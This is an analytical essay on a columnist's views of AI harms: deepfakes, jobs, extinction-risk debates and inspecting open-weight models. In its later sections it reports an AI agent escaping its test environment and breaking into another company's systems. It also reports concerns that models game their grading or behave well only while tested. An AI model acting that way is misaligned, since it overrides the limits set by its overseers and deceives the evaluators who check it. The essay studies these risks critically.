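On 26 September 2024, about two weeks after her column, South Korea extended its ban on making and distributing such images to possessing, saving or watching them. People who do so now face up to three years in prison or a fine of about $22,000, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?* A year later, Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025) found that the technology and its misuse had become more sophisticated, and described victims' constant fear that a former partner might make or circulate images of them. In July 2026 a dedicated team in Seoul was still finding such material and trying to get it taken down, according to the OECD's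 *AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography Sparks Digital Sex Crime Crisis in South Korea* (2026).

These penalties fall on users, whereas Thorbecke wanted the AI industry to build safeguards into its tools. Later events make her approach look sensible. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reported that the two countries moved in January 2026 to block Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, over sexually explicit deepfakes. Grok is a mainstream product from a well-known company, so regulators can hold someone responsible, which is much harder with an anonymous Telegram channel. And if most offenders are teenagers, built-in safeguards may deter them more than the threat of prison.

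*To hold Big Tech accountable, focus on the harms* (The Japan Times, 2024), another of her September 2024 columns, is about online abuse in general. It opens with Rajeswary Appahu, a Malaysian TikTok creator who died by suicide a day after she told police that users were threatening to rape and kill her. One of the people accused later received a 100-ringgit fine, about $23. Malaysia's communications minister cited her death to defend a plan to license large social media platforms. Thorbecke wanted effective safeguards, but she called the plan "far-reaching and opaque", doubted that it would have prevented the death and worried that officials might misuse the power.

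The plan covered platforms with at least eight million users in Malaysia and gave them until 1 January 2025 to apply for a licence. The free-speech group Article 19 (2024) shared her concern and objected especially to restrictions on "harmful" content that is not illegal. Malaysia has since made the licensing of large platforms automatic. *Broad protections for free speech have real costs* (2026), a reader's letter in The Star defending this change, complains that critics put speculative fears of overreach above harms that are already visible. Thorbecke also puts visible harms ahead of hypothetical ones, which could lead to the same conclusion, but she was unwilling to give a government that much power.

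She says even less about AI-made misinformation. In her 2026 columns on companionship, eldercare and jobs, it comes up only when she briefly mentions the Pope's warning about manipulative content.

### Jobs and the first rung of the ladder

Thorbecke is both sceptical and alarmed about AI's effect on work. In *AI washing is masking an insidious labor crisis* (March 2026), she argued that many companies blame AI for job cuts that have other causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic, because investors reward them for it. Crypto.com, for example, had cited AI when it cut 12% of its staff. She found little evidence in such announcements of how AI had replaced anyone. In Japan, nearly 30% of the 246 listed companies in one survey were adding staff after adopting AI.

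Thorbecke is alarmed about AI's effect on beginners. AI still makes things up, so experienced people have to check its work. Those people learned by doing junior tasks, badly at first and under supervision. A company that gives those tasks to a model saves money now but will later have nobody who can check the model's work. She made much the same argument about AI in classrooms.

The employment studies of 2026 are mixed but fit this double view fairly well. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper nonetheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics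 Canada's findings fit her view less well. The agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that another cause was at least partly responsible.

Figures from elsewhere in Asia support her doubts about mass layoffs. Employment in Philippine call centres, an obvious target for chatbots, nearly doubled over ten years to two million, according to Fortune. The economist Torsten Slok notes that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, and expects that job losses would appear there early if AI were displacing office workers at scale. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a national unemployment rate is weak evidence of who gets a first job.

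All these numbers measure the effects of models that companies had already adopted, and the models keep improving. Thorbecke's argument, however, depends on AI remaining unreliable enough to need expert checking. If errors became rare, companies would have less reason to regret losing a generation of trainees, and the trainees would be worse off than she predicts.

She returned to the subject twice in June. In a Taipei Times (2026) column, she called retraining a potential "comforting lie". She cited a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI is likely to affect 27% of workers in advanced economies, more than 120 million people. She also cited Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who says retraining has been among the worst-performing labour policies. Thorbecke would prefer real-time data on which jobs are changing, insurance for people between jobs, and public investment in care and education.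 Her jobs and eldercare columns overlap on care work. She notes that wages in caring jobs, often suggested for displaced office workers, won't rise just because unemployed programmers apply.

The day after that column appeared, Bloomberg published *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't*. Chinese courts had begun to side with workers whose employers had replaced them with AI. In an April case, the court said that companies cannot dismiss people or cut their pay unilaterally because of technological progress (Fortune, 2026). Thorbecke welcomed the rulings but thought lawsuits were too slow and intimidating to deal with a shock on this scale.

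More workers have won since. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou, surnamed Wei, whose company dismissed him with 41,000 yuan (about $6,000) after AI took over his work. An appeal court agreed that the dismissal was illegal. But ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* points out that employers can get round such rulings by using short-term contracts or not replacing people who leave, so Thorbecke's doubts seem justified.

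She also recognized that strong protection for existing jobs can discourage companies from creating new ones. That would hurt the beginners she worries about most, in a country where youth unemployment was 16.9% in March 2026. Lawfare attributes that figure partly to weak private hiring and the property slump, so AI is at most one cause among several.

Her most consistent demand is disclosure. In March she wanted any company that publicly blames AI for layoffs to explain what the technology did, what productivity gains the company measured and how many jobs it actually cut. A company could avoid that duty by not mentioning AI. In June she asked more broadly for disclosure of AI-related job cuts, and urged companies to share data on how AI is changing individual tasks. The task data would help, but a rule about cuts would miss much of the damage she fears, because a company can stop hiring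 graduates without laying anyone off.

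## How she weighs present harms against extinction warnings

Thorbecke puts present-day harm first, but she does not dismiss existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control over the future. She doesn't estimate in her columns how likely such a catastrophe is, so readers have to infer her view from what she worries about and what she asks governments to do. Her view has shifted as AI has improved.

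### Three columns

In September 2024 OpenAI released models that it said could "reason", and acknowledged that they increased the risk of someone misusing AI to create biological weapons. Thorbecke opened a column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, with this admission. She complained that the United States still had no federal AI regulation after almost two years of warnings. Many people, she wrote, dismissed the warnings as a distraction from nearer harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, but lawmakers had done little about those harms either. She ended with a recent call for a global system of governance from eminent computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Many people thought the scientists were wrong, but she wrote that the risks seemed "too high to entirely write them off".

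By June 2025 she was more suspicious of the industry. Her column that month, which NDTV carried, was about Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Yamakawa had proposed that humans and AI live in symbiosis as equal partners, on the reasoning that nobody was going to stop development anyway. He thought Asian cultures would find this easier to accept, and Thorbecke saw some truth in that. In one survey only 25% of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, against 64% of Americans. (That tells us how people feel about the machines, and nothing about whether the machines would make safe partners.)

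In the same column she wrote that the industry's talk of "far-off" catastrophes was partly "meant to distract" people from nearer harms, such as job losses, alleged copyright infringement and abandoned climate goals. But she also regretted that the safety debate had languished, and asked governments and universities to prioritise independent research on large-scale risks. These positions are consistent if she objects to the industry as the source of the warnings. A company that sells AI has a motive to choose which dangers the public hears about, and she recalled that social media platforms had little incentive to share what they knew. She gives no evidence, however, that anyone in the industry intended to distract the public.

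Thorbecke ranks these risks most plainly in her February 2026 column on companionship, where she was often less worried about a chatbot-built atomic bomb than about people "outsourcing meaning".

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of far-off AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms happening now. It became popular again in September 2026, when a wave of warnings came out of Silicon Valley. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made the charge against executives who were getting rich as they warned. Thorbecke only asserts the argument, in a sentence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from press articles and blogs, roughly as follows:

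1. Talk of existential risk increases AI hype and investment.
2. It helps technology executives to dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps AI companies to keep public discussion on future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

O'Connell (2026) supports the claim about investment in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, arguing that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and serve the industry's need for capital. Funding for generative AI did rise at the same time as the warnings, growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings attracted the money. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people.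 More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Many of the people who warn of extinction have no product to sell, though executives are prominent in the debate. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton left Google mainly to be free to criticise it. The charge that companies want to regulate themselves is more accurate. When California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to make companies liable for severe harm, such as the release of a biological weapon, OpenAI opposed it and said that Congress should legislate instead, which in practice meant no law because Congress had passed none.

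If companies were using extinction warnings to steer public discussion, they would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives soften their language for the press and admit their fear privately. In his resignation message, quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026), he also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." This is one man's account, and some people called it a publicity stunt, but his giving up his job is some evidence that he was sincere.

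Politicians have clearly paid attention to extinction warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, notes that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. But that attention has not always led to laws. In her 2024 column, Thorbecke described American lawmakers who were neglecting both present harms and extinction risk, so it is hard to blame the neglect of one on the other. China, meanwhile, had regulated deepfakes in 2022 and has since added loss of control to its official list of AI risks.

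The last premise assumes that concern for one danger leaves less for the other. But the two dangers sometimes overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI can make other existential risks worse, in which case reducing present-day harm also makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether concern for one danger reduces concern for the other is partly an empirical question, and two political scientists have tested it.

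### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 people each from Britain and the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various dangers, how likely each danger was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

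The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants still rated as more likely than existential ones.

In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (P = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop, so the difference was probably due to chance.

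This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about deepfakes. Gilardi concluded, in a University of Zurich press release, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But the participants read a few headlines once, long before the warnings of 2026, and they could rate every danger as serious. A parliament has to decide which bill to debate, and a funder has to decide which researchers to pay. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also don't refute Thorbecke's remark about the industry's motives, since a company can try to distract people and fail.

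### Uranium and pathogens

Thorbecke argues that the atomic bomb is less of a worry because its builder would still need raw materials like uranium. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a chatbot can supply instructions but not fissile material, which states guard closely.

Biological weapons are a harder case for her. Swoboda and colleagues describe the fear that AI will spread expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens just as gene synthesis becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. Small groups could then attempt attacks that once required a state. The obstacle she relies on, the need for rare material, is much weaker there, and she knew about the danger, because her 2024 column begins with it. Cyberattacks need no rare material at all. In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), she describes how a small Californian security company used AI tools to build an attack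 that could take over an account on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, within seconds. She therefore chose the example of misuse that is easiest to set aside. That example also has no bearing on systems that escape control by themselves.

Her ranking could still be right if reliance on chatbots is common and catastrophe is extremely unlikely. But severity matters as well as likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction once AI reached human-level intelligence. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, a 0.05% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to four million expected deaths. Many people distrust such calculations, with some justification, because a guessed probability multiplied by a huge number can outweigh any documented harm. Thorbecke might reasonably reject this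 approach, but her column offers no other way to compare the harms.

### How far off is superhuman AI?

In the Yamakawa column, she questioned whether computers would ever become smarter than people but did not rule it out, writing that it was "yet to be determined whether we'll ever get there". Two months earlier, the scholars Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had raised similar doubts in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI is better understood as a technology like electricity or the internet than as a potential superintelligence.

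Many forecasters now expect human-level AI soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The project also expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. According to Digg, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave about a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower bar set at roughly the level of a typical person, by the same date.

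Warnings of an AI takeover have become as urgent. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

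These predictions could be badly wrong. Legg's employer sells AI, and the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. Thorbecke's sentence also remains literally true, since superhuman AI has not arrived. But her argument in 2025 relied on the words "far-off", which don't fit a danger that serious researchers expect within three years, when a pupil whose schooling she worries about would still be at school.

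A small slip in her reporting makes the danger seem more distant. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), published in October, she describes Coxon as warning that AI's makers think it could kill everyone "within a decade". In his message, he said "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away.

Even so, that column takes loss of control more seriously than anything she wrote in 2025. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thorbecke still rejected "cult-like deference" to all-powerful machines, but she wanted policymakers to act before the next incident was "more than just a warning shot". In December, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), she called herself a sceptic, made fun of the phrase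 "machine God", and described rogue AI as "clearly a cross-border conundrum". She seems to have accepted much of the concern while still disliking how Silicon Valley talks about it.

### What she wants governments to do

In her 2024 column, Thorbecke recommends that American regulators write narrow laws against known harms and work with the industry on guardrails for distant ones. Her model for the narrow laws is China, which requires labels on digitally altered content and protects people against the use of their likeness without consent. Chinese courts have also ruled in favour of artists and voice actors. She admires Chinese regulators for dropping some of their most daunting demands after companies objected, though she acknowledges that the government's motives include keeping the party in power.

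Narrow laws can still have blunt effects, as China's rules on companion chatbots did. *Loving Something Unsupervised* criticizes platforms for removing custom personas when they could have redesigned them, and describes the distress of users who had grown attached to one.

The other half of her recommendation depends on companies that want guardrails, but she reports in the same column that many of them fought California's bill. She has since asked for more. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), she told Silicon Valley to tone down its "fearmongering" if it did not intend to act on its warnings. Five days later she wrote that "pace the frontier", a slogan for slowing AI development that more than a thousand people had endorsed, was "incredibly hollow". She thought a vague call to slow down was a feeble response from people who sincerely feared extinction.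 She wanted policymakers to demand "maximum transparency" about risks as companies discover them, instead of disclosures months after an incident.

The criticism of the slogan is fair, but it also applies to her own proposal. If the warnings are right, transparency would let the public know about the danger but wouldn't necessarily stop it. She would probably reply that cooperation has to begin somewhere. The Californian researchers told WeChat's owner, Tencent, about the flaw, and Tencent fixed it quickly. She argues that if the United States and China cannot cooperate on dangers like this, they have little hope of managing worse ones. On this view, dealing with present-day harm is a starting point for dealing with existential risk, so the two no longer compete. But this was an easy case, because Tencent wanted to repair its own product and knew how, whereas nobody has a comparable repair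 for a system that resists control.

Thorbecke has been most consistent in refusing to accept China as an excuse for not slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. Thorbecke answered this argument in 2024 by pointing out that China had advanced rapidly despite heavy regulation. In December 2026 she added that a Shanghai laboratory had tested five leading open-weight models, found early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, and shown that these abilities can be measured. She also expects a government obsessed with control to have little desire for machines that escape it.

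These points refute the claim that regulation would give China the lead. They do not show that China would agree to slow down, and so far it hasn't. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on a slowdown. In an analysis Thorbecke cites, Chinese developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of 857 model releases, although she sees recent improvement.

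### Inspection instead of faith

In September 2026 she addressed the question of whom to believe more generally, in a column that the Taipei Times reprinted. She argued that people should trust what they can check, and that national origin is a poor guide to whether an AI model is reliable. She gave the example of open-weight models, which a business can test before relying on them. Public trust alone is also a poor guide to reliability. She cited a survey in which 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 32% of Americans, though Chinese developers had rarely published any evidence of safety.

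She relies on two tests. The Swedish Defence Research Agency examined whether public bodies could use DeepSeek's models. It found no technical backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) and no misleading functions beyond stock answers on Chinese politics. It concluded that government bodies could use the models after a local security analysis and some adaptation, but it did not recommend DeepSeek's public website or app. An organisation that runs the models on its own servers can keep the data inside its network.

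The other test came from Cognition, an American company that sells coding tools to banks and government agencies. Cognition built one of its main models by further training Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. It then tested the result for propaganda, censorship and security weaknesses, and found that it performed about as well as leading American models. Cognition also tried to reproduce an earlier finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong. Such words made no statistically significant difference in newer models or in Cognition's own tool.

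Unlike the Swedish agency, Cognition had a product to defend. It also tested a model it had already altered, so its result is weak evidence about the original Kimi. Both tests covered an ordinary customer's worries, such as leaked data and slanted answers. Neither was designed to test whether a model would try to escape control or help someone make a weapon.

Inspecting weights has a more basic limit, which is that nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. In practice, inspection mostly means running the model and watching what it does, so testers can find only the behaviour they think to provoke. Someone who had never mentioned Tibet, for example, would have missed the flaw CrowdStrike discovered. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only while it is being tested. Testers also can't learn from the weights what data the developer trained the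 model on. Running a model on a closed network protects data whatever the model is like, but no set of tests can give the same assurance about its behaviour.

Openness also helps people with bad intentions. A business that can retrain a model to remove its political bias could remove its safeguards in much the same way, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Thorbecke doesn't mention this in her column on trust. But in December she praised Zhipu for reviewing security before releasing a model's weights in stages, and thought it notable that Alibaba had kept its more powerful model closed. Outsiders cannot download and examine a closed model, so the policy she welcomed as safer also prevents the kind of inspection she had recommended in September.
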